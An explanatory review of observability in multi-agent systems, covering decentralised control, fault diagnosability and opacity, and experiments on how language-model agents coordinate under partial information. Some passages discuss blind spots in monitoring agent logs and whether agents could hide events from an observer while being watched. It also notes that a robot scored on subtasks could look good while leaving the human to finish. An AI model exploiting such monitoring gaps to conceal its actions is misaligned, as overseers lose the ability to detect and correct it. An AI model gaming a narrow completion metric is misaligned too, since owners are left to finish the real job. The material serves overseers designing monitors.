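|---|---|
| A forklift has entered through either gate | Lock if at least one supervisor reports a forklift |
| Forklifts have entered through both gates | Lock only if both report one |
| A forklift has entered through exactly one gate | Lock if the two reports differ |

The third rule might apply if a lone forklift waits in the doorway for its partner. Neither of the other combinations can enforce it, whatever the supervisors report.

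Yin (2026) proves in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* that no algorithm can take any finite-state system and decide whether two observers could each send a single bit so that checking whether the bits differ always gives the right answer. The proof starts from the problem of whether a given list of replacements can turn one string of letters into another, which was already known to be undecidable.

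The first two combinations are easier to analyse because a given change in one supervisor's report always pushes the decision in the same direction. If one supervisor changes its report from "no forklift" to "forklift", the door can only become more likely to lock. When the system compares the reports, the same change can lock or unlock the door, depending on the other supervisor's report. Yin argues that the methods engineers have developed over the past three decades rely on this consistent direction.

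Sending complete records to a central office doesn't remove the difficulty. Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give an example that can be applied to a warehouse where requests and dispatches should alternate, but a fault may cause extra dispatches at the end. Requests and dispatches are logged separately. Suppose there is one request and two dispatches. The request log fits a normal run with one of each, and the dispatch log fits a normal run with two of each, so neither log alone reveals the fault. Anyone with both logs can detect it by comparing the totals.

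No algorithm can decide, for every finite-state system, whether someone who pools the separate logs will always be able to answer such a question. Tripakis and Rudie show that an algorithm can decide whether at least one observer will always be able to answer it from its own log. This requirement is stricter, and the warehouse example does not meet it.

Pooling is hard to analyse because separate logs don't record how their events interleaved. A single log that recorded requests and dispatches in order would count as one observer, and an algorithm could then decide whether that log was enough. An overseer who can choose how to keep records therefore has good reason to preserve the order of events across agents.

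### Whether a fault will show

The fault an overseer cares about may not appear in any log, in which case the overseer has to infer it from what happens afterwards. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, explains when this is possible, using four small systems. Imagine them as conveyor belts that normally send one pulse every second and may develop a fault that no sensor detects directly:

- On belt 1, a red light comes on two seconds after the fault and stays on.
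- On belt 2, the pulses continue as before.
- On belt 3, the fault suppresses a single pulse, and the pulses then resume.
- On belt 4, a red light eventually comes on, but there is no limit to how long it might take.

A fault is *diagnosable* if, whenever it occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has. As in Halpern and Moses's definition, the observer knows this only if the fault occurred in every run that fits the record. The fault is diagnosable on every belt except belt 2, where a faulty run looks exactly like a normal one.

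On belt 3, the observer needs a clock, because without one a log with a missing pulse looks the same as a normal log. On belt 4, the observer will eventually find out, but perhaps too late to act. An overseer who must act within ten minutes needs a guaranteed limit on the delay, which belt 4 can't provide.

The opposite of diagnosability is *opacity*, where the observer can never be sure the event happened, as with the fault on belt 2. Opacity is a defect when the event is a fault but desirable when the event is private, such as a patient opening a medical record. Many events are neither diagnosable nor opaque because an observer can detect them in some runs but not in others, so it helps to know how often.

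### Putting a number on observability

Mu and Pang calculate this probability in *On Observability Analysis in Multiagent Systems* (2023). Their method requires a model of the system that gives the probability of each step, an event of interest, and a table of what the observer sees when each action occurs, which might be the action itself, a vaguer signal or nothing. They state such questions in oPATL, a language that extends an existing logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about and how likely they are to succeed.

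The calculation sorts all possible runs into those where the event occurs and those where it doesn't. It then discards each run in the first group that looks the same to the observer as some run in the second. The total probability of the runs left in the first group is the chance that the event occurs and the observer can be certain that it did.

One example is a file-sharing network of seven computers. Computer 1 requests a file that computer 7 holds, and the request passes at random from one computer to the next. The request has a one-half chance of taking the right turn at each of three points, and computer 7 then sends the file with probability two thirds. The chance of a download is therefore ½ × ½ × ½ × ⅔, or about 0.083. Computer 4 is spying on the network and sees some of the messages, including the download itself. The degree of observability is also about 0.083.

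The number is small only because downloads are rare; computer 4 detects every download that takes place. Mu, Motamed and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2025), avoid this problem by dividing by the probability of the event, which would give the file-sharing example a degree of 1. In their logic, oPSL, the observer can see information about states as well as actions.

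In the paper's example, one agent sends a message while another tries to copy it. The copying fails 80% of the time, succeeds and triggers a warning 10% of the time, and succeeds without a warning 10% of the time. The sender sees the warning but can't otherwise tell whether the message was copied. The degree of observability is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the sender detects half of the successful copies.

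Both measures count only certainty. A sender who gets no warning can still calculate an 11% chance of theft (0.1 / 0.9), but this doesn't add to the degree. The measures are also very sensitive to false alarms. If even one safe message in a million triggered a warning, a warning would no longer prove a theft, and the degree would drop from 0.5 to zero, though the sender would hardly notice the difference. The probability of theft given the record would be more useful to an overseer with noisy sensors.

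oPSL can also express questions about what agents could hide if they tried. For example, an overseer could ask whether, for any policy agent 1 might follow, the other agents have policies under which an event is at least 90% likely but agent 1 would be certain of it no more than a tenth of the times it happens. This matters if the agents might adapt to being watched.

Answering such questions is computationally demanding. Mu and Pang built a prototype on PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, and tried it on small examples. In the worst case, their method needs memory that grows exponentially. Questions in oPSL are undecidable in general, even for a system with one agent. They become decidable if every agent acts only on its latest observation, but the memory Mu and colleagues' algorithm needs then grows doubly exponentially with the size of the system and triply exponentially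 with the length of the question. The restriction is also serious, because Red needed its history just to remember which aisle Blue had gone to.

### When nobody has the model

All these methods need a model of how the system behaves. Even *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026), which studies how to stop an intruder from working out which agent did something, assumes that the intruder knows the full model and lacks only some observations. That assumption is often reasonable for a conveyor belt, because engineers designed its states and transitions.

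Nobody has such a model of a language-model agent, or a list of its possible states to check. It is even unclear which messages to count as the same event, because messages with different wording may have the same effect, and a small change in wording may change the effect. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that models of complex systems may be unavailable, inaccurate or too costly to build. It suggests future research on adapting the theory to protect private information in language-model systems.

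Experiments can reveal a blind spot in the monitoring of language-model agents even without a mathematical model of those agents. If two runs of the same agents differ in some important way but leave identical records, nobody can reliably detect that difference from those records. An investigator could look for such pairs by running the agents many times. Failing to find any would not prove that the records are sufficient, because the agents might behave in ways that none of the test runs showed.

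A monitor can also check recorded events against a rule without knowing how the agents work. Suppose the rule is that no agent may delete a customer's file. If the log includes every deletion, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as one appears. But it can't confirm that the rule will hold for the rest of the run without knowing what the agents might do next. If the log misses a deletion, the monitor can't infer that it happened.

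The software around the agents is easier to model. An engineer can specify which agent may call which tool, which agent may pass work to which, and which steps need approval. If the software enforces these limits, they form a discrete-event system with known rules. The engineer can then check whether the available monitors are enough to block a forbidden tool call. The check would cover who sent a message and when, but not whether its contents were true.

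## Experiments on seeing a partner's activity

Researchers have no exact model of a language-model agent, but they can change what it observes and measure how well it then works with others. The earliest experiments of this kind used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward.

### Training together, acting apart

If Red and Blue learn at the same time, a move that once worked for Red may later fail because Blue's policy has changed. A common remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes as widely adopted for cooperative tasks. During training, the learning program receives every agent's observations and perhaps the full state. The resulting policies must then run without this extra information.

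One such method, MAPPO, trains a *critic* alongside the policies, a second network that estimates from the full state how much reward the team will earn. This estimate helps the program judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The agents don't need the critic once training ends. In a related method, IPPO, each agent has its own critic, which doesn't see the full state. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that the two methods performed almost identically on a set of combat games, so the full state may add little even during training.

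### Reading intentions in Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test of whether agents can work out each other's intentions. Two to five players each see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team scores a point for each card it plays in ascending order within its colour, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token on a hint, such as "your first and third cards are red". A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify every card it needs, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

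Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol play in that order. The white 1 is on the table, but no red card is. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. Carol will probably assume that it is the white 2 and play it. Bob can see that it is the red 2, which nobody can play yet. If Bob trusts Alice, the best explanation is that he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, so he should play that card before Carol's turn. Bob learns about a card he cannot see from Alice's choice of hint to Carol, and one hint gets two cards played.

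This depends on Alice and Bob reasoning in the same way. Bard and colleagues found that agents trained together could play reasonably well with each other but were extremely unreliable with unfamiliar partners. For example, the agents might have learned to treat any hint about a colour as a request to discard the oldest card, a convention an unfamiliar partner would be unlikely to guess.

Language models seem to depend less on private conventions of this kind. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five. When different models played together, their score fell between the scores that the weaker and stronger models got when playing with copies of themselves. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialised programs. These models,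 such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

Ramesh and colleagues also varied how much help the players got. The basic prompt described the position and what each player had learned directly from hints. A fuller prompt added a list of what each card could still be, advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly improved, and two of them gained an average of 2.7 points. All but one of the other models got worse, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet losing 4.1 points. Because the fuller prompt changed several things at once, it is unclear whether the extra information or the advice lowered these models' scores.

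### Winning without looking

For several years, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was the most popular test of centralised training. Each agent controls one soldier in a battle against the computer and sees only what is within a fixed range of that soldier. By 2022, the best methods won almost every battle, which looked like good evidence that agents could learn to coordinate with limited views.

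Ellis and colleagues trained policies that observed only the time step and which soldier they were controlling. Such a policy can't react to anything, so it amounts to a fixed list of moves. On some maps, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations, and they failed to learn anything useful on only four of the 14 maps.

This works because SMAC battles always start with the same units in the same places and involve little randomness. Similarly, if the same orders arrived in the same sequence every morning, Red and Blue could memorise a day's work and do it with their cameras off.

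A random environment may still fail to test coordination, because each agent may be able to work out everything relevant by itself. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's present or future actions, and the second agent does not know it and cannot infer it from its own observations. SMAC had little of this because soldiers could see further than they could shoot, which let them see most of what they needed.

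Their replacement, SMACv2, randomises the soldiers and their starting positions. Policies that see only the time step fail on all its maps. In a harder version, the first soldier to spot an enemy can always see it, but each of the others can see it only with some probability, even at close range. The trained teams won nearly every battle on some maps when that probability was 1, but they struggled to win even a modest share when it was 0 and did hardly better when it was one half.

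Hiding the information made little difference until Ellis and colleagues also removed a list of currently available attacks. The list was meant to help the learning program, but it also revealed which enemies were within range. Researchers who restrict an agent's observations therefore need to check what other information it receives.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random seed. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked how far this problem extends beyond SMAC by training agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. An agent without memory acts only on its latest observation, so if it does as well as one with memory, success in that scenario isn't evidence that agents inferred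 anything from their histories.

Memory significantly improved the score in only 16 of the 37 scenarios:

| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|
| Simple movement and signalling tasks (MPE) | 3 of 3 |
| Maps based on SMAC | 9 of 9 |
| Maps based on SMACv2 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated robot bodies, with a separate agent for each part (MaBrax) | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, a kitchen game | 0 of 5 |
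| Overcooked V2, which adds hidden information | 0 of 11 |

Memory helped on all nine SMAC-style maps. This is compatible with the finding that agents could win many SMAC battles without using observations, because a fixed list of moves can win even if a policy with memory does better. Memory may also help partly by letting an agent count steps.

When memory doesn't help in a scenario, the audit can't establish whether the scenario is too easy to need memory or too hard for the training method to exploit it. In Hanabi, skilled players use what happened earlier in the game, but the two standard training methods in the audit, MAPPO and IPPO, didn't benefit from memory. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what these methods learned and that better methods might produce different results.

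In their audit, Tessera and colleagues also tried to measure whether agents depend on each other's private information. They estimated how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history already reveals. By this measure, private information mattered in 26 of the 37 scenarios, including one of the five Overcooked layouts and nine of the 11 in Overcooked V2. The difference between the two versions fits the purpose of the redesign. However, an agent that acts only on its own history can't respond to anything outside it, so an exact calculation would always give zero. The estimates rely on condensed histories and limited samples, and a positive result may partly reflect those limitations. The comparison of agents with and without memory is stronger evidence because it uses their scores directly.

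According to *MASBench*, most tests of language-model teams measure whether a team completes a task from start to finish, so they can't show what each way of collaborating contributes when agents see only part of the environment.

### Household tasks with a partner

In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) built a large set of such tasks in simulated homes. A simulated human and a robot receive a request such as "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink." Both can carry objects, but only the human can do things like wash dishes or fill cups. They know the layout of the house but usually have to search for the objects.

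Chang and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to compare ways of controlling the pair. When one model controlled both agents and had complete information about them, they finished in an average of 2,298 simulation steps. With a separate copy controlling each agent, the pair took 3,295 steps, more than the 2,519 a single agent took alone. The success rate was about the same in all three cases. The separately controlled agents often repeated each other's work or moved objects irrelevant to the request.

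People coordinated much better with each other than with a robot. In tests with 129 participants, two people needed 2,370 steps to finish a task, compared with 3,047 for one person alone and 4,268 for a person working with a robot run by the same Llama model. When a smaller model trained on examples of the tasks ran the robot, the person and robot needed 3,443 steps, still more than one person alone.

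These comparisons show that coordination failed, but not which information the agents lacked. The single controller knew where both agents were, what both had found and what both were about to do, and any of these might explain its advantage.

### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, varied three kinds of information separately on 1,000 PARTNR tasks. The two agents used separate copies of the same language model and could not talk. In the basic condition, each kept a record of the objects it had seen itself, including any that its partner was holding. The researchers then switched each of these on or off:

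- **Sight of the partner.** When both agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". Otherwise, it learns only that its partner is in another room.
- **Exchange of object knowledge.** When the agents are in the same room, their records of where objects are and what condition they are in are automatically combined. The combined record does not show which agent supplied which fact.
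- **Prediction.** Each time an agent plans, it must name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran these eight combinations with four models, for 32 runs in total. The table gives the results without prediction. Each cell shows the success rate, the average number of steps and the wasted effort (the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily).

| Model | Neither | Exchange only | Sight only | Both |
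|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% / 4,214 / 62.3% | 54.3% / 4,914 / 69.6% | 58.8% / 4,022 / 58.5% | 62.3% / 3,781 / 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% / 3,056 / 39.4% | 76.9% / 3,041 / 43.0% | 76.2% / 3,425 / 36.5% | 77.5% / 3,095 / 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% / 4,118 / 44.3% | 79.9% / 3,081 / 38.2% | 81.2% / 3,193 / 33.0% | 81.1% / 2,911 / 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% / 3,857 / 38.2% | 82.2% / 2,951 / 34.8% | 83.6% / 3,112 / 28.1% | 82.4% / 2,794 / 27.5% |

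Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models, from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek and from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini. An agent that sees its partner pick up an apple has no reason to fetch it. The effect on success was too small to distinguish from chance.

Exchanging object knowledge helped mainly by reducing search. It cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek without changing their success rates. For these two models, sight alone saved almost as many steps, and having both was only slightly better than having either one.

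For the smallest model, Llama 8B, sharing information without seeing the partner lowered success from 60.9% to 54.3% and increased both steps and wasted effort. The fall in success is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. Adding sight of the partner brought success back up to 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't tell who was responsible for the changes in its record. For example, if Red's map shows shelf 17 in a new place, Red may set off to fetch it without realising that Blue is already dealing with it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by labelling each shared fact with its source and checking whether the harm disappears.

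In a further test, both Llama models knew where everything was from the start. Their tasks took 43% fewer steps, but 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort remained, as did 86% of the larger one's. Most of the duplication therefore came from poor coordination, not from ignorance about the objects. Seeing the partner still reduced wasted effort in this test. In *Theory of Scene*, by contrast, agents that knew the global state did about as well without a record of the others' past actions as with one. This may be because a partner's current action is more useful to know than its past ones, whose effects are already visible in the scene.

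The robot completed 52–61% of the subtasks in every run and usually finished before the human, a difference that doesn't show in the averages for the pair. Szlatincsán and colleagues think this is partly because the jobs only the human can do tend to come last. For example, a cup has to reach the sink before anyone can wash it. Sight and exchange saved time mainly by shortening the period when only the human was still working. A household robot judged by the number of subtasks it completes could therefore do well while leaving its owner to finish the job alone.

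### The cost of having to predict

Requiring an agent to predict what its partner would do before acting lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a combination of sight and exchange, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. If prediction had no effect and the pairings were independent, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 2,000 experiments. The pairings share the same tasks and models, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

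The exception was Llama 8B with exchange alone, where success rose from 54.3% to 56.2%. That rise could be due to chance, although wasted effort also fell, from 69.6% to 62.7%. Having to guess what its partner was doing may have partly made up for not being able to see it.

Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents committed to their predictions too early. An agent that expects its partner to bring the second cup may leave the job to it, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody brings the cup. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 pairings, which fits this account, since agents that leave jobs to each other duplicate less work. DeepSeek's results also fit. Prediction lowered its success by 7.1 points when it had neither sight nor exchange, but by only 2.4 points when it had both and predicted more accurately. The Llama models did not show this pattern.

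The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a description of the actions available to the partner. Each model had at most 250 tokens (word fragments) for its whole answer, with or without a prediction, so a model that made a prediction had less room to reason about its own next step. Repeating the experiment with a separate token limit for predictions would show how much this mattered.

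Prediction also raised the share of planning steps in which agents mentioned their partners from 10–53% to 55–100%, while success fell. Without prediction, the models that mentioned their partners most were also the most successful. For an overseer who reads agents' reasoning, frequent references to a partner are therefore not a reliable sign of good coordination, especially if the prompt asks for them.

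### Recognising an action and predicting the next

The agents planned at different times, so when one made a prediction, the other was usually in the middle of an action. Suppose the human is walking to a table with a cup and will then put it down. If the robot predicts "walk to the table", it has recognised the current action but not predicted the next one.

Szlatincsán and colleagues scored every prediction in two ways. The lenient score accepts the partner's current action or its next one, while the strict score accepts only the next one. Under lenient scoring, a program that simply repeated the partner's current action would be right every time until the partner finished, even without inferring the partner's goal. Recognizing the current action can help an agent avoid duplicating work, but the agent needs to predict the next action to prepare for it.

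The best model, Llama 70B, named the right type of action about 56% of the time under lenient scoring, but at most 35% under strict scoring. Across all the models, strict scoring lowered this accuracy by more than a third. It also halved the apparent benefit of seeing the partner, from about 14 percentage points to 7 for Llama 70B. When Llama 70B had the location of every object, seeing the partner improved its lenient score but not its strict one, so seeing the partner only made it better at describing what it saw.

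The lenient scores counted only the type of action, such as picking up or putting down. When Llama 70B got the type right, it named the wrong object or place about a third of the time. Doing the task well did not guarantee good predictions. DeepSeek had the highest success rate of the four models, but its robot was the worst at predicting its partner's actions when it could neither see the partner nor exchange information with it.

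### How far the results carry

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each setting only once. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between two cells of the table could be due to chance. Effects that recur across models are more reliable, especially the drop in wasted effort when agents could see their partner's activity and the drop in success with prediction.

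The simulation also gave agents exact information about what their partner was doing and combined their records without error or delay, and every possible physical action worked as intended. Real cameras make mistakes, which can reduce success rates. In the original PARTNR tests, the rate fell from 57% to 30% when the agents had to identify objects from simulated camera images. Seeing the partner's activity also gave each agent its partner's current view of the room, so some of the benefit may have come from that extra view.

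The simulated human was another copy of the language model. In the PARTNR tests, real people compensated for the robot's mistakes and succeeded on 91–92% of tasks with a robot partner, so they might also cope better than the simulated human with a robot that predicts badly.

All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models might make predictions accurate enough to be worth acting on, but the results don't show a clear trend in that direction. DeepSeek, the strongest of the four, lost the most from prediction when it had neither sight nor exchange.

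### Exchanging plans with neighbours

The household agents couldn't state their intentions, so they had to guess each other's. In *MACRO-LLM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents exchange plans, but only with their immediate neighbours. In one task, eight vehicles drive in a line and try to keep steady gaps. In the other, districts of a city choose restrictions to contain an epidemic, and each district sees only its local data.

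At each step, the agents work as follows:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself and recommends actions for its neighbours. It then imagines the next few steps and revises the proposal if the result would break a rule.
2. Neighbours exchange their proposals, along with a summary of conditions around them.
3. If their proposals disagree, they revise them and exchange again. Information travels one link further with each round, so after three rounds, it can reach an agent from four links away.
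4. When neighbours agree or reach the maximum number of rounds, each agent chooses its own action.

If the results then get worse, each agent reviews what went wrong and adjusts its longer-term plan.

The summaries contain an average and a measure of spread instead of the full data. For an agent in the middle of a line, the average can poorly represent the vehicles around it. Suppose the two vehicles ahead travel at 20 and 22 metres per second, and the two behind at 10 and 12. The average is 16, which is not close to any of the four speeds, and the variance is 26. If the agent summarises each side separately, the averages are 21 and 11, and the variance within each side is only 1. Chen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the reward changes, that the error from using averages is at most proportional to the variance. Separate summaries therefore give a tighter limit on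 the error.

When the vehicles had to catch up with a target, the method kept steadier gaps than its rivals. With GPT-4o, its gaps had a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.99 for the best agents trained by reinforcement learning and 4.00 for a method in which GPT-4o agents infer hidden information from their beliefs about others. When the vehicles had to slow down, the method again kept the steadiest gaps, but two of the systems trained by reinforcement learning matched the target speed more closely.

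The epidemic results varied more. In the New York simulation, the method ended the epidemic in 11 to 25 days, depending on the language model, while the best competing method took 52. In the Helsinki simulation, it took 10 days with GPT-4o and 46 with DeepSeek V3.1, while the best competing method took 13.

Imagining the future seems to have helped the vehicle agents, whereas predicting a partner's next action harmed the household agents. Removing the component that makes and checks proposals caused the largest loss of steadiness in the gaps between vehicles. One likely reason the two studies differ is that a neighbouring vehicle could correct a mistaken expectation before any vehicle acted on it. But the studies used different tasks and models, and removing the component also disabled the agents' method of judging each other's proposals, so the comparison can't isolate the value of prediction.

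Exchanging plans also takes time. Chen and colleagues say their system is suited to setting a general course, not to controlling a vehicle from moment to moment. In one test, they consulted the language model 90% less often and used a simpler controller between consultations. The vehicles still coordinated better than those using either of the two rival methods in that comparison.

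## Experiments on information held by others

The vehicles in Chen and colleagues' experiment exchanged plans and summaries at every step, so they didn't have to decide what the others needed to know. In most teams, agents have to decide this, often without knowing what information their teammates already have.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test of whether groups pool what their members know. In a *hidden profile*, everyone receives shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also receives private facts. The group has distributed knowledge of the right option from the start, but members can identify it only by combining their private facts.

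Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the test to language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. Each leader then learns one more fact:

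- Leader 1 learns that the river is just below the bridge.
- Leader 2 learns that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Leader 3 learns that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Leader 4 learns that a massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. The villagers should therefore drive to North Hill, which looked like the worst choice. A leader who knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has little reason to mention the truck.

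People often fail such tests. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups discussed much more shared than private information, and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups with complete information. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fact known to several members is more likely to come up and be repeated. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group will hear a fact known to all four 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact known to only one 30% of the time.

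Li and colleagues tested groups of four people on three of these tasks and paid them for correct answers. When people had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly before discussion. When the facts were split among members, 12.5% chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% after a 15-minute chat. For agents running GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 73.3%, 0.8% and 23.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the accuracy gap between split and full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

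### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when each had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. This left 57 of 200 candidates.

Across 15 models, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. GPT-5 nano did no better after discussion than before it. Models that reasoned well alone were not reliably better in groups.

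The tasks were chosen because isolated agents get them wrong, so these results don't show how often ordinary teams fail. Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that their information differed. An engineer building a team usually knows about the difference and can mention it in the prompt.

On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Both scores are well below the 73.3% that single agents scored with all the facts. The standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from mentioning facts that seemed minor.

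### Making agents disclose what they know

A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because nobody draws the right conclusion from them. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
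| Short exchange protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The software adds everything an agent knows to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly once the software disclosed all the facts, so the main problem on these tasks was agents not sharing the facts they held. Gemini's agents must also have overlooked facts that others had mentioned, because they did much better when given a summary, which can contain only what has already been said.

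The exchange protocol is less drastic than full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol doesn't mention that the agents have different information. Because agents give both facts and objections, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

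The scores for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low on these 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on them but 55.0% on all 65, so the gains might be smaller on the full benchmark. The high scores with full disclosure don't depend on that comparison.

Objections alone had mixed effects. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy on a smaller set of tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Longer discussion didn't consistently raise accuracy either. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10.8% with five rounds, 23.3% with 15 and 13.3% with 20.

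Discussion generally helped larger groups less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and only 0.6 in groups of seven. Groups of different sizes had different tasks, and there were only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes. But larger groups have more private facts to pool, and the tasks are designed so that every private fact matters.

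### Newer models and a moderator

Babu and colleagues repeated the test with 12 models, some of them newer. Groups of agents running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, answered 43.1% of the tasks correctly when the agents took turns speaking. That is better than most of the earlier models did, but still far below the 95.4% that the same model scored when it had all the facts. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

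Babu and colleagues then added a controller that moderates the discussion without seeing the private facts. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller measures disagreement from these reports and checks whether the latest message added evidence or repeated what the group already knew. It then tells one agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer new evidence or share the facts that best separate the options. It sends requests for evidence to whichever agent has spoken least.

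With the best version of this controller, average accuracy rose from 26% to 83%. Babu and colleagues also removed the four instructions one at a time. Accuracy fell most without the instruction for a quiet agent to share its facts, which suggests that unshared facts were again the main obstacle.

For 11 of the 12 models, the moderated groups with the best controller for that model also outscored single agents that had all the facts, by the widest margins among smaller models. Those single agents had no discussion in which to catch their mistakes. Moderation also takes a lot of computation, because the controller tries every available instruction before each message and compares the results.

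A stronger model can't make up for facts it never receives. In an experiment by Han, 16 clue cards jointly identified one of 12 possible answers. Agents copied their cards into a shared table, and the software rejected any entry that didn't match its card. Three agents with two cards each, some of them duplicates, were right 26% of the time. With four cards each, they were right 96% of the time, and four agents with four different cards each were always right. The four-agent team used an 8-billion-parameter model and beat a 70-billion-parameter model without the shared table by 58 percentage points.

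### When honest reports convey nothing

Agents often report a conclusion instead of the evidence behind it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, ask when this is enough. They set out three requirements for communication between agents:

- *Sufficiency*: the kind of message agents send can contain what the decision requires.
- *Selection*: the sender picks out the relevant evidence and sends it.
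- *Use*: the recipient draws the right conclusion from what arrives.

Suppose Red knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and Blue knows which one the warehouse sent. Each type is equally likely in both cases. Whichever connector Red sees, there is a 50% chance that the other one matches, and the same is true for Blue. Both can honestly report 50%, but someone who hears both reports still can't tell whether the order is right, as they could if Red and Blue named the connectors instead.

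Chu and Shen measure the loss as

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

where Y is the outcome, S is the information everyone shares, P is the agents' probability reports and U is their private evidence. H is the average uncertainty that remains. In the connector example, one full bit of uncertainty remains after the reports and none after the evidence, so Δ is one bit. This loss doesn't depend on how well the agents reason.

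In other cases, probabilities are enough. Suppose three agents each read a separate sensor on a machine, and each sensor is right 70% of the time. All three know the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time. Beforehand, the machine was equally likely to be faulty or sound. The inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent's own sensor reading multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, which makes them 7 to 1, so every agent reports a probability of 87.5%.

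Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Someone with all the readings would calculate the same probability. The method works because the sensors' errors are independent once the machine's condition is fixed. The connectors lack this independence because each matters only in combination with the other.

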